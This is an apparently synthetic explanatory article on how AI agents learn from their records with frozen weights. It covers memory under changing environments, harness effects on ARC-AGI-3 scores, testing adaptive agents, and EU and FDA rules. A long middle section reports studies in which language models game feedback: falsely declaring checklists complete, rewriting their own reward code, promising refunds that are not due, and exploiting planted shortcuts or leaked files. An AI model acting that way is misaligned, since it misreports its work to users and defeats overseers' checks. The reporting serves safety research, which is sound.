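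Part of the difference may come from how the agent has to use its record. When a radio transmitter goes silent, the agent only has to remember it from an earlier scan. An agent that keeps old sales data has more to base its forecast on. In poker, the agent has to infer an opponent's habits and then change its own play, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

The error margins also understate the uncertainty. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and the margins leave out the random variation in that single run. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a stricter comparison, in which the versions with and without memory also have the same budgets for context, retrieval and computation.

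### When old experience misleads

Halfway through the database series, the database changes. One change adds a column with updated prices for electronics but leaves the old column in place. A query that worked before still runs, but it returns an outdated price without any error message. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep early, wrong beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

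Experience from one environment can also mislead an agent in another. The Apple and San Diego researchers tested agents with records from different environments. Records from each of the other three environments raised success on xarray but lowered it on AppWorld.

Run and Ding propose judging an entry in the context by its effect on the current decision, which they write as

$$\nu_t(c_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_t,a_t \mid C_t) - Q(s_t,a_t \mid C_t \setminus \{c_i\})\big]$$

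Here $Q$ is the expected future reward from the agent's next action, first with entry $c_i$ in the context and then without it. The entry is useful if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative. Its age and original success are not enough to determine which, because after the rewards change, a recent success may be the most misleading entry, and an old one may become useful again if earlier conditions return.

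The remedy therefore depends on how the environment changes:

| Type of change | What the agent's memory has to do |
|---|---|
| Sudden | detect the change quickly and suppress older evidence |
| Gradual | give recent evidence more weight |
| Recurring | store evidence by phase and retrieve it when the phase returns |
| New kinds of task or action | recognise that the record doesn't cover them |

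Many of the techniques come from older work on bandits with changing payouts. One is the sliding window, which uses only the latest results. Suppose arm A has won 80 of 100 pulls when its payout rate drops from 0.8 to 0.2, while arm B's rate is 0.5. A gambler who uses A's average over all its pulls stays with it for about another 100 pulls, until it has 100 wins in 200. If she counts only A's last 20 pulls, its average falls to 0.5 after about 10, so her regret is about 3 instead of 30. However, the smaller sample makes her estimate noisier when payout rates are stable, and after she switches to B she has no new results to show whether A has recovered.

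A system that drops its oldest attempts when its record is full keeps a sliding window of recent evidence, while one that stops adding attempts keeps its oldest evidence permanently. The two rules performed almost equally in the Apple and San Diego experiments, but the environments there never changed, so this is weak evidence of how the rules would compare after a change such as a database migration.

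An agent can also see a change where there is none. In the sales series, one agent received a single score of 0.945 out of 1 for 75 forecasts. The score gave it almost no information about any one product, but it concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York. It then forecast about 230 a year for five years. The next score was 0.936, and the agent decided that it had underestimated the same product and raised its forecast from 321 to 580.

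Run and Ding recommend testing memory on at least one case where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should recover old evidence. Both are needed because a system can pass the first by keeping only recent results, or the second by keeping everything. The poker series in CL-Bench comes close to this, because two of its three opponents return after a break. Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first task after each change in a series, before the agent had any new feedback. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on these tasks, so nearly all their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

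### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game by playing it

In ARC-AGI-3, even the setting is unfamiliar. An agent plays turn-based 2D puzzle games without instructions and must act to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. After each action, it receives only a text version of the new screen and its current level number, so the only reward it can see is reaching the next level.

Relative Human Action Efficiency scores the agent by how many actions it needs compared with human players, so solving a game by trying everything scores lower than working it out quickly. The agent is not told how its play is scored. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Humans can solve all the games, but doing so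 efficiently is harder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent on the benchmark's semi-private games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that decides, among other things, what goes into its context. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own way of managing context, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The scores below are percentages.

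| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures are each harness's best result, at different effort levels. At maximum effort on both, the gap is 36 points. With the Provider Adapter harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score, and the model scores higher with no reasoning than it does at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

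OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same effect.

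Neither organisation gives separate scores for the two changes. Astra's score without reasoning still rises from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent, which suggests that keeping the reasoning isn't the whole explanation, assuming the model produces no hidden reasoning at that setting.

Models' scores are comparable only when they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from both harnesses.

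With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Its notes show some of what it retained, using a compact shorthand for object positions, inferred rules and planned moves. One entry records that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carries nothing and faces west. ARC Prize reports no run in which Astra lost its record between levels, so these scores do not separate what the model learned during a game from the skill it already had at such puzzles.

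## When the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour

An agent that improves from feedback gets better at whatever the feedback measures. If the score captures the goal only partly, the agent can end up scoring well without achieving the purpose of the task. This is reward hacking, which many authors call specification gaming, and it can happen without any change to the weights.

Suppose a company's support assistant answers customers who ask for a refund after the deadline. The company wants customers to get correct information, but the assistant's replies are scored only by customer ratings. Earlier replies and their ratings stay in the assistant's context.

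| Attempt | Reply | Rating out of 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deadline has passed, so there is no refund | 1 | yes |
| 2 | The same, with an apology and an explanation | 3 | yes |
| 3 | The refund is on its way | 5 | no |

In both revisions, the model reads a low rating, works out what might raise it, and tries that. The apology raised the rating and served the company's goal, but the false promise raised it further while defeating that goal. The record doesn't show which revision served the goal. Because the false promise is now the best-rated entry, a model that follows its record will repeat it.

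### The 2024 demonstrations

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview without any extra training. They adapted five tasks from earlier work by Denison and colleagues, in which a model can earn a high reward only by misbehaving. From least to most serious, the misbehavior is agreeing with the user's philosophical views, overrating the user's weak poems, declaring an unfinished checklist complete (in two of the tasks, one with a warning that the user will check), and altering the code that computes the model's own reward.

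After each attempt, the system showed the model its reward. If the reward was below a threshold, the system asked the model to reflect on how to do better and try again, with all earlier attempts and reflections in the context. The series ended at the first success.

On the checklist task without the warning, models almost never gamed the task in a single attempt. GPT-4o mini never did so in 10,240 attempts, GPT-4o in 0.2 per cent of 1,024, and o1-mini in 1.1 per cent of 256. With repeated rewards and reflections, GPT-4o mini gamed the task in 2 per cent of series, and the highest rate among the other models was 97 per cent. Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase, since ten independent attempts at o1-mini's single-attempt rate would include gaming only about 10 per cent of the time. The more capable models gamed the task more often and after fewer reflections. Neither GPT-4o nor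 GPT-4o mini ever altered its reward code.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini on high-scoring attempts from such series. In two of three runs, the trained model occasionally altered its reward code on a first attempt, which never happened when the training data came from single attempts. Training can therefore carry a strategy that a model finds in context into its weights, although these experiments were small and their results varied a lot between runs.

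The experiment's design made gaming unusually likely, because an honest answer always brought another low score and another request to do better. The experiment also never had the model reflect without seeing a reward, so the request to do better may have mattered more than the score. That would fit the KAIST finding that language models barely use reward values.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used an essay task in which a model could raise its scores by improving its writing. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge of 23 college application essays over five rounds of revision. Human graders scored the essays by the same written rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation,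 gave scores close to the human ones. The two judges had the same weights and read the same essays, so the inflated scores came from the preceding conversation.

The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when one of them saw more rounds than the other, though a moderate gap could easily go undetected with 23 essays per condition. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so. The human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

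Another 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and others, deals with side effects. As Jane Pan and colleagues describe it, a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The evaluation used simulated humans. The score measured engagement but did not penalize toxicity.

### Gaming in recent models

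*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users don't want. For example, a customer service agent can avoid asking angry customers for a rating, and a sales agent can record an invalid sale to meet its quota. Three settings involve coding. Every frontier model tested, all from 2025, gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

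They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rates rose by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms after this training. The average increase was 43 per cent in the non-coding settings and 301 per cent in the coding ones. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them. All six models also gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlap for three of them.

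Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested 12 newer models on 21 text games. They planted unintended shortcuts in the games so that a program could detect each use. On average, models used a shortcut at least once in 17.2 per cent of three-game series, with rates ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind of shortcut was a poor predictor of its rate for another. GLM-5.1 used a leaked file about its opponent in 60 per cent of series but tried to manipulate the opponent in only 5.7 per cent. In a separate experiment with five models, the models generally used shortcuts more as the games got harder.

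The AI Safety Gridworlds, small test environments from 2017, allow a more direct comparison between a score and its purpose. In several of them, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the environments to text and tested four models without telling them the goal. The table gives average rewards in two of the environments.

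| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed / hidden | Boat Race, observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a square that reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score always includes the penalty. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap between the observed and hidden scores doesn't show that they were exploiting the supervisor's absence.

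In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit. GPT-5 mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, collecting reward without making progress. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the Thinking model completed laps and earned more on both scores. Two models had negative observed rewards, so their results look more like poor play than reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning on these environments did produce a clear gap between observed reward and hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which had shown no such gap before training. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22 with a hidden score near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the gap appeared even when a model saw its last ten steps instead of two and was prompted to explore.

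### Habit, prompt or feedback

A model may game a task because it learned to do so in training, because the prompt encourages it, or because feedback in the context has rewarded it. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experiment must keep the weights and instructions fixed and change only the feedback.

The four pairs of reasoning models and the trained gridworld agents show the effect of training, since the weights changed and the tasks stayed the same. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how much a prompt can matter even after such training. Two small Qwen models were trained with prompts that included a sentence inviting them to use a loophole, and they used it almost every time. Without the sentence, they almost never did.

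Some of the eight settings in the study of reasoning models give feedback between attempts, but the study did not vary that feedback, so the rates in those settings can combine all three causes.

Roth and colleagues came closer to isolating feedback when they had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in context. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often first used the shortcut only after several games, and then almost always used it again. Two other models never used it. The late start is weak evidence of learning, because a model with an independent 20 per cent chance of using the shortcut in each game would play the first three games without it about half the time. The repetition is better evidence that the context matters. But it doesn't show learning from reward, since language models tend to copy what is in their context anyway, and the experiment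 had no version that cleared the context between games.

In the cleanest test, *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models false feedback on 184 programming problems. It swapped the expected results of two visible tests for each problem, so that a correct program would fail them. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program, up to eight times. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed hidden, accurate tests.

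| Model | First program | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to revise programs | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| The same, with some false feedback in training | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |

With accurate tests, on a slightly larger set of problems, the Qwen model trained to revise rose from 46.6 to 56.9 per cent over eight revisions. With the false tests, the same weights fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept improving when the tests were accurate. GPT-5's results went up and down because it tended to follow the latest test, often undoing a bad change when a correct test came next.

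Most of these failures look more like misplaced trust than cheating. For most models, the most common error was to conclude that they had misread the problem and solve a different one that fitted the false test. Few models wrote the false answer into the program. The Qwen model trained to revise was an exception and did so in 435 of its 855 identified cases.

The effect of feedback also depends on training. Before training, 229 of Qwen3 8B's programs passed all the correct visible tests as well as a false one. After training, the number rose to 855, though some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a program had to pass all the correct tests to count. When Chen and colleagues added false feedback to the training data, the number fell to 85. The model's score after eight revisions on a separate benchmark fell slightly, from 38.0 to 37.4 per cent.

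### Better rewards and clearer instructions

These could be seen as faults in the set-up, most of which an accurate reward or a clear instruction would remove. The programming results largely support this for rewards, since the same models improved when the tests were right. But an accurate reward can be hard to build. The judge in the essay experiment had the same rubric as the human graders, and its scores still drifted away from theirs.

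Instructions also reduce gaming, but unevenly. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Gaming dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the two settings where a program has to pass a faulty test. Allowing models to skip an impossible task brought gaming in the data-entry setting below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which was at 7 per cent. The equivalent option worked less well in the faulty-test settings. In the text games, an explicit ban reduced gaming in all five models that Roth and colleagues tested, but did not eliminate it.

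These instructions name the exploit or rule out cheating in general. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers often won't know every exploit in advance, so a specific ban would probably help less in real use. Stating the goal is easier, but it had a limited effect in Boat Race, where it raised the hidden score of Qwen3-235B Instruct from −9.1 to 22.0. The Thinking version reached 48.4 without being told the goal.

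Models can also stop following an instruction when the feedback keeps contradicting it. In the checklist task from *Honesty to Subterfuge*, models were told to report truthfully and almost always did on a first attempt, but they began to misreport after repeated low scores for honesty. None of these experiments combined an explicit ban with such a long series of contrary feedback. The faulty-test settings, where bans helped least, return test results after each attempt, but the sales setting also returns a message that the quota is still unmet, and the ban worked there.

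## Whether experience or specification fixes what a deployed system can do

A model's abilities can change after its developers have tested it, frozen its weights and released it. Many of the agents in the earlier experiments had frozen weights and still got better, or sometimes worse, as their records grew. How much of a deployed system's competence can its developers fix in advance, and how much depends on what the system encounters in use?

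### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI is better understood as comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform a defined task for a client, such as translating a text or designing a part. He rejects the common picture of a single agent that learns, acts and improves itself. General intelligence would be a property of the whole collection, because some of the services would develop new ones. A typical service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, so goals such as acquiring more resources would only interfere with its task.

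People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because she performs well. Drexler thinks that definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. The two usually go together in people, but an expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still solve hard problems. In AI, he writes, separating them is standard practice. A learning algorithm trains the system, and each released version can then be a "fixed, stable software object". One of his examples is reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape an agent during training but the trained agent acts without them.

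Drexler accepts that deployed systems will produce experience to learn from, but he expects most of the learning to happen centrally. If 10,000 self-driving cars send their experience to one developer, they gather it 10,000 times as fast as a single car would. If the developer corrects each new error promptly after the first car makes it, any given car has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that first car. A car that learned alone would have to make every error itself. Central learning also lets the developer test the upgraded software before any car runs it. Drexler considers this important for safety because control over AI depends on fairly predictable behavior, and a system that has to learn to perform is potentially unstable.

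In-context learning complicates this picture, because a released model's competence can change while its software stays fixed. Drexler partly allows for such cases, writing that learning algorithms "typically" train systems that don't contain those algorithms. He cites the 2016 networks of the Duan and Wang groups, in which reinforcement learning produced another reinforcement learning algorithm. These networks are exceptions to his point about rewards, since the Wang group's network played at chance level without the reward in its input.

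His main claim, however, is only that learning during use is optional, which is true because a developer can build a system that starts every task with an empty context. But that system loses the gains from experience, which in many deployments are the reason for keeping a record.

### One agent in two databases

The argument that competence depends on experience starts from the in-context policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C_t)$. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but the agent and its environment write the record $C_t$ together. If the agent starts in state $s_0$ with an empty context, the probability that it reaches state $s_t$ with record $C_t$ is

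$$P(C_t, s_t \mid s_0) = \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, C_i)\; P_E(r_i, s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The first factor is the probability of the agent's action at step $i$, which the developers fix when they freeze the weights. The second is the probability that environment $E$ responds with reward $r_i$ and next state $s_{i+1}$, and the developers may know very little about it. The agent's behavior at step $t$ depends on both. A test in another environment, with an empty context, measures where the agent starts and what it can learn during the test, but not what it will be able to do after a month in use.

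Suppose two shops use copies of the same agent to answer questions about their sales. The clothing shop's database stores amounts in dollars, and its staff delete cancelled orders. The hardware shop's database stores amounts in cents and keeps cancelled orders, marked with status 9. In March, each shop had $48,200 in sales, and the hardware shop also had $1,800 in cancelled orders.

When a user at each shop asks for the March total, both copies add up the amount column. The clothing shop gets the right answer, while the hardware shop gets 5,000,000. The user there replies that the figure is far too high, and the agent divides by 100 and gets 50,000. After another complaint, it finds the status codes and leaves out the cancelled orders. From then on, it makes both corrections without a reminder. After twenty questions, both copies answer reliably, but they use different queries for the same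 request.

If someone swapped the two records, the copy in the clothing shop would divide by 100 and report March sales of $482. If someone cleared both records, the copies would behave alike again, and the hardware shop's users would have to repeat their complaints. So the ability to answer the hardware shop's questions depends on both the weights and the record.

The effect can be large. On CL-Bench's database questions, Claude Code scored more than twice as high with its history as without it. Records from other environments can also hurt performance, as they did on AppWorld.

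Central learning would not remove this dependence. An agent can learn from the experience of a thousand other shops to check the units before it adds up a column, but it can't learn from them that this particular shop stores amounts in cents. Drexler's speed-up assumes that the agents work in similar environments, so it applies to what the shops have in common. The developer could collect each shop's record and send back an update for that shop alone, which would allow testing before release, but the agent would still be learning from one shop's experience, with a delay.

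### What developers can fix in advance

Frozen weights limit what an agent can learn, because they fix its action probabilities for every possible context. But this limit is of little use on its own. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 75,776 tokens, the maximum in the Apple and San Diego experiments, there are about $10^{378{,}880}$ possible full contexts. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them, and there is no known way to determine a language model's limits from its weights. In particular, a low score with an empty context does not show that the model would still score low after some experience. An agent that can save a working program and run it later can also do things that its network could not do alone.

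Another reply is that a reset restores the tested system. It does restore the tested weights and the empty context, which is an advantage over in-weights learning, where the developer has to keep an old copy of the parameters. But a reset also has to clear every other place where the system keeps experience, including note files and stored memories, and it doesn't undo the agent's changes to its environment. If the hardware shop's agent saved a comment about status 9 in a shared file, it may read the comment again after the reset. Resets also have to be frequent enough. In the essay experiment, the judge's scores had become inflated within five rounds of revision, so a reset at the end of each day would have come too late. More frequent resets make the system easier to test but limit what it can learn.

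The most persuasive reply is that developers can specify how a system learns without specifying the policy it ends up with. UCB1, a bandit rule, is an example. Two gamblers who use it at different machines end up pulling different arms, because their behavior depends on their experience. Yet Auer and colleagues' bound on regret covers every bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, so the rule guarantees a level of performance before either gambler starts playing.

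The equivalent for the shops would be a guarantee that the agent learns any database's conventions within, say, twenty questions. Language models have no such guarantee, and GPT-4 often abandoned the best arm of even a simple bandit. The theorem about decision-pretrained transformers assumes a perfect fit, which the networks in the Purdue tests did not reach. Developers of language-model agents can specify the inputs to learning, such as which attempts enter the record and how long it may grow. These choices affect the outcome but do not determine it, since identical ScienceWorld set-ups produced very different scores.

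Limits on actions are easier to specify. If the hardware shop gives its agent an account that can only read the database, the agent can't delete a table through that account, whatever its record contains. But such a limit prevents only harm that someone foresaw, and it doesn't make the agent's answers correct.

Ordinary software also depends on its history, but programmers can prove some things about its behavior that hold for any history. Nobody can predict the balances in a bank's ledger before the customers arrive, yet programmers can prove from the code that each balance will equal the sum of its entries after any sequence of deposits and withdrawals. No such general proof is known for a language-model agent. Its state is free text, any part of which may affect the next action, and its response to that text comes from training. Until someone finds a proof, developers have to test what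 an agent does with a long record.

### Whether the aim is also specified

UCB1's aim is written into its formula, which favors arms with high average rewards. A trained agent may have acquired its aim during training, and its developers may not know exactly what that aim is.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes a system that training has optimized for a purpose from a system that itself optimizes for something. An image classifier is trained to make few errors, but it generally doesn't perform any optimization when it runs. The training algorithm does, by searching through possible parameters, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs an optimization algorithm, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer. Safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer. The paper uses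 the term inner alignment for the problem of what a mesa-optimizer's objective will be and how to align it.

The concept seems to fit RL² well, since reinforcement learning produced a network that itself searches for the best arm. Drexler separates a reinforcement learning system from the agent it produces and sees the separation as a point of control, but he warns that these levels "can be collapsed". In RL², they are partly collapsed because the network that acts also learns from reward.

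A system's return can rise in context without any objective inside the network. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer only to predict another learner's next action, and the transformer's play improves because the learner's did. The transformer might represent the reward as a goal, but the improvement alone doesn't show that it does.

The best-understood mechanism is temporal-difference learning implemented by small transformers. They optimize inside the forward pass, but for accurate predictions rather than reward, and they do not choose actions. The evidence that language models learn to seek high scores is weaker still, since inverting the scores hardly changed the results of the model that the KAIST researchers tested on programming problems.

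A poor result can come from a wrong belief as well as a wrong aim. The sales agent that reports $482 may be trying to give the correct total. Better evidence about the units would then fix the error, and changing the agent's goals would not help. The claim that an agent is a mesa-optimizer is therefore a hypothesis about its mechanism, and it needs evidence beyond a learning curve.

Developers can still test which signal an agent follows when two conflict. The company behind the support assistant in the last section tells it to give correct information, but customers give the highest ratings to false promises. The developers could run copies with the same weights and instructions on the same customers, but give half the copies accurate ratings and the other half ratings that reward false promises. If the share of false promises rises only in the second group, the feedback is overriding the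 company's instruction, and the company has not fixed the aim that governs the assistant's behavior, whatever the mechanism inside the network. A control group whose record contains the same replies without ratings would separate the effect of the ratings from the tendency to copy earlier replies.

### Testing a system that changes as it works

Suppose agent X solves 50 per cent of its tasks, however long it works. Agent Y solves 30 per cent at first and gains one percentage point per task until it reaches 70. A test with an empty context ranks X above Y, but Y catches up after 20 tasks and is 20 points ahead after 40. Now suppose the tasks are ones the developer wants the system to be unable to do, such as breaking into other computers, and the limit is a success rate of 60 per cent. Both agents pass the empty-context test, but Y reaches the limit after 30 tasks.

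A learning curve, which plots success rate against experience, would show whether experience changes what a deployed system can do. It has to cover at least as much experience as the deployed agent will be able to keep, because the trend can change after the last point measured, sometimes abruptly. A test that stopped after two games of Wordle would often have missed the shortcut that some models in Roth and colleagues' experiment adopted later.

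One curve covers only one order of tasks, and the 22 xarray tasks can be ordered in 22!, or about $10^{21}$, ways. If testers try five random orders and all go well, up to 45 per cent of orders could still go badly, at 95 per cent confidence (the chance of five good results would then be 0.55⁵, or about 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 good results in a row. Each run should also have its own random seed. Testing random orders gives little information about a user who chooses tasks to steer the agent, so testers should also search deliberately for harmful orders.

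Limiting an agent's memory can make it much easier to test. Under the Apple and San Diego rule, the agent stops adding attempts when its record is full. It then starts every task with the same weights and the same text, so testers could examine it like any other release. On xarray, the fixed record scored about 4 points lower than replacing old attempts, though the difference could be due to chance. This set-up is close to Drexler's model, in which learning ends before release, except that the fixed product consists of weights and a record. However, the record goes out of date when the environment changes.

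If the record keeps changing, operators have to test the agent again as it accumulates experience. Since the record is usually text, this is fairly simple:

1. Save the agent's current record, including any notes and stored memories.
2. Load it into copies of the agent that have no access to the real environment.
3. Run a standard set of tasks on the copies, then discard what they add to the record.
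4. If the copies fail, restore the last record that passed.

The operators should also run the same tasks with an empty record. If the agent fails both with and without the record, the record is not the cause. They could also load the record into another customer's agent to see whether its lessons apply generally or, like the hardware shop's, only in one place.

The interval between tests limits how long a detectable fault can last. If faults begin at random times and the operators test every 50 tasks, a detectable fault will last about 25 tasks on average before a test finds it. A change in the environment or in the source of the feedback should also prompt a test, because old evidence may then mislead the agent. Each test covers only the record the operators saved, and the next entry may change the agent's behavior again.

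### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (Article 3(1), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements.

Article 43(4), reproduced in full in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried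 out" (European Commission, *Recital 128*).

This is the 2024 wording of Article 43(4). The EU amended the Act through a regulation of 8 July 2026, so the paragraph now in force could differ. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes.

Neither the article nor the recital mentions weights or context, so any answer about adaptation with frozen weights is an interpretation. On a broad reading, the exception covers such adaptation, because an agent that has learned to divide by 100 has automatically adapted how it carries out its function. On a narrow reading, the exception does not apply, because the record is only input. The recital refers to changes in "the algorithm and the performance", and one could say the algorithm stays the same when the weights are frozen.

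The broad reading seems better for an agent that carries its record from task to task. The recital defines learning by its effect on how the system works, and Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system, which includes more than the model. The narrow reading is more plausible for a chatbot that keeps nothing after each conversation.

If the broad reading is right, the provider has to determine the changes in advance. The sales agent's provider could not list every policy the agent might end up with, but could describe what the agent may learn, from whom, and how large its record may grow. It is unclear whether such a description would be specific enough to count as determining the changes in advance.

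Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes how a system's risk or performance may change while its own software stays the same. In one case, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings to change a hiring system's scoring weights and lower its shortlist cut-off. This may shift the risk, although neither the code nor the training data has changed. In another, a hospital's system for assessing surgical risk gets an update, and a separate, unmodified system that uses its scores to set alarm thresholds may then perform worse. These cases don't involve an agent with a growing record, but they raise the same difficulty, because a system's behavior depends on more than the parts its provider changes.

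Schnurr also points out that general-purpose systems, which include many language-model agents, usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose. The test for a substantial modification compares a system with its assessed state, so it doesn't apply directly to them. For example, if personnel staff often ask an office assistant to compare applicants, and it keeps a record of these requests, it might begin to rank applicants without being asked. Schnurr raises a similar problem for agents that act in high-risk areas although no operator deployed them for that purpose, and he thinks the existing rule on changes of purpose doesn't suit them well. When he wrote in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. The high-risk rules will apply only from late 2027 or 2028.

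### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI generally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get such changes authorized in advance by submitting a plan that describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and a significant departure from the plan will probably require a new submission.

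For changes that software makes automatically, the FDA suggests that the manufacturer set clear limits on their range and decide the acceptance criteria for each change beforehand. The manufacturer should also state how often the changes will occur, for example yearly or continuously, and whether they will be the same on all devices or differ between hospitals or patients. The document is not binding. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same points about automatic and local changes.

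Whether this covers adaptation with frozen weights is again a matter of interpretation. The 2024 text applies to devices whose manufacturers plan "modifications to the AI model", and the FDA describes training data as the data that define a model's weights, connections and components. On a literal reading, adding text to the context does not modify the model. But the FDA also refers to devices that adapt to new data during use, and the duty to seek authorization applies to changes to the device as a whole. In-context learning therefore fits the guidance's purpose better than its wording. The FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with it before submitting a plan.

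Such a plan might cover a hypothetical assistant that monitors patients on a ward and keeps the last 200 alarms and the nurses' responses in its context. If the nurses often dismiss alarms, the assistant could learn to stay silent when it should raise one. The manufacturer's plan might let its alarm threshold move by at most 10 per cent, list the ward's alarm history as the reason for local differences, and require it to detect at least 95 of 100 dangerous cases in a fixed test with its current record of alarms and responses loaded.

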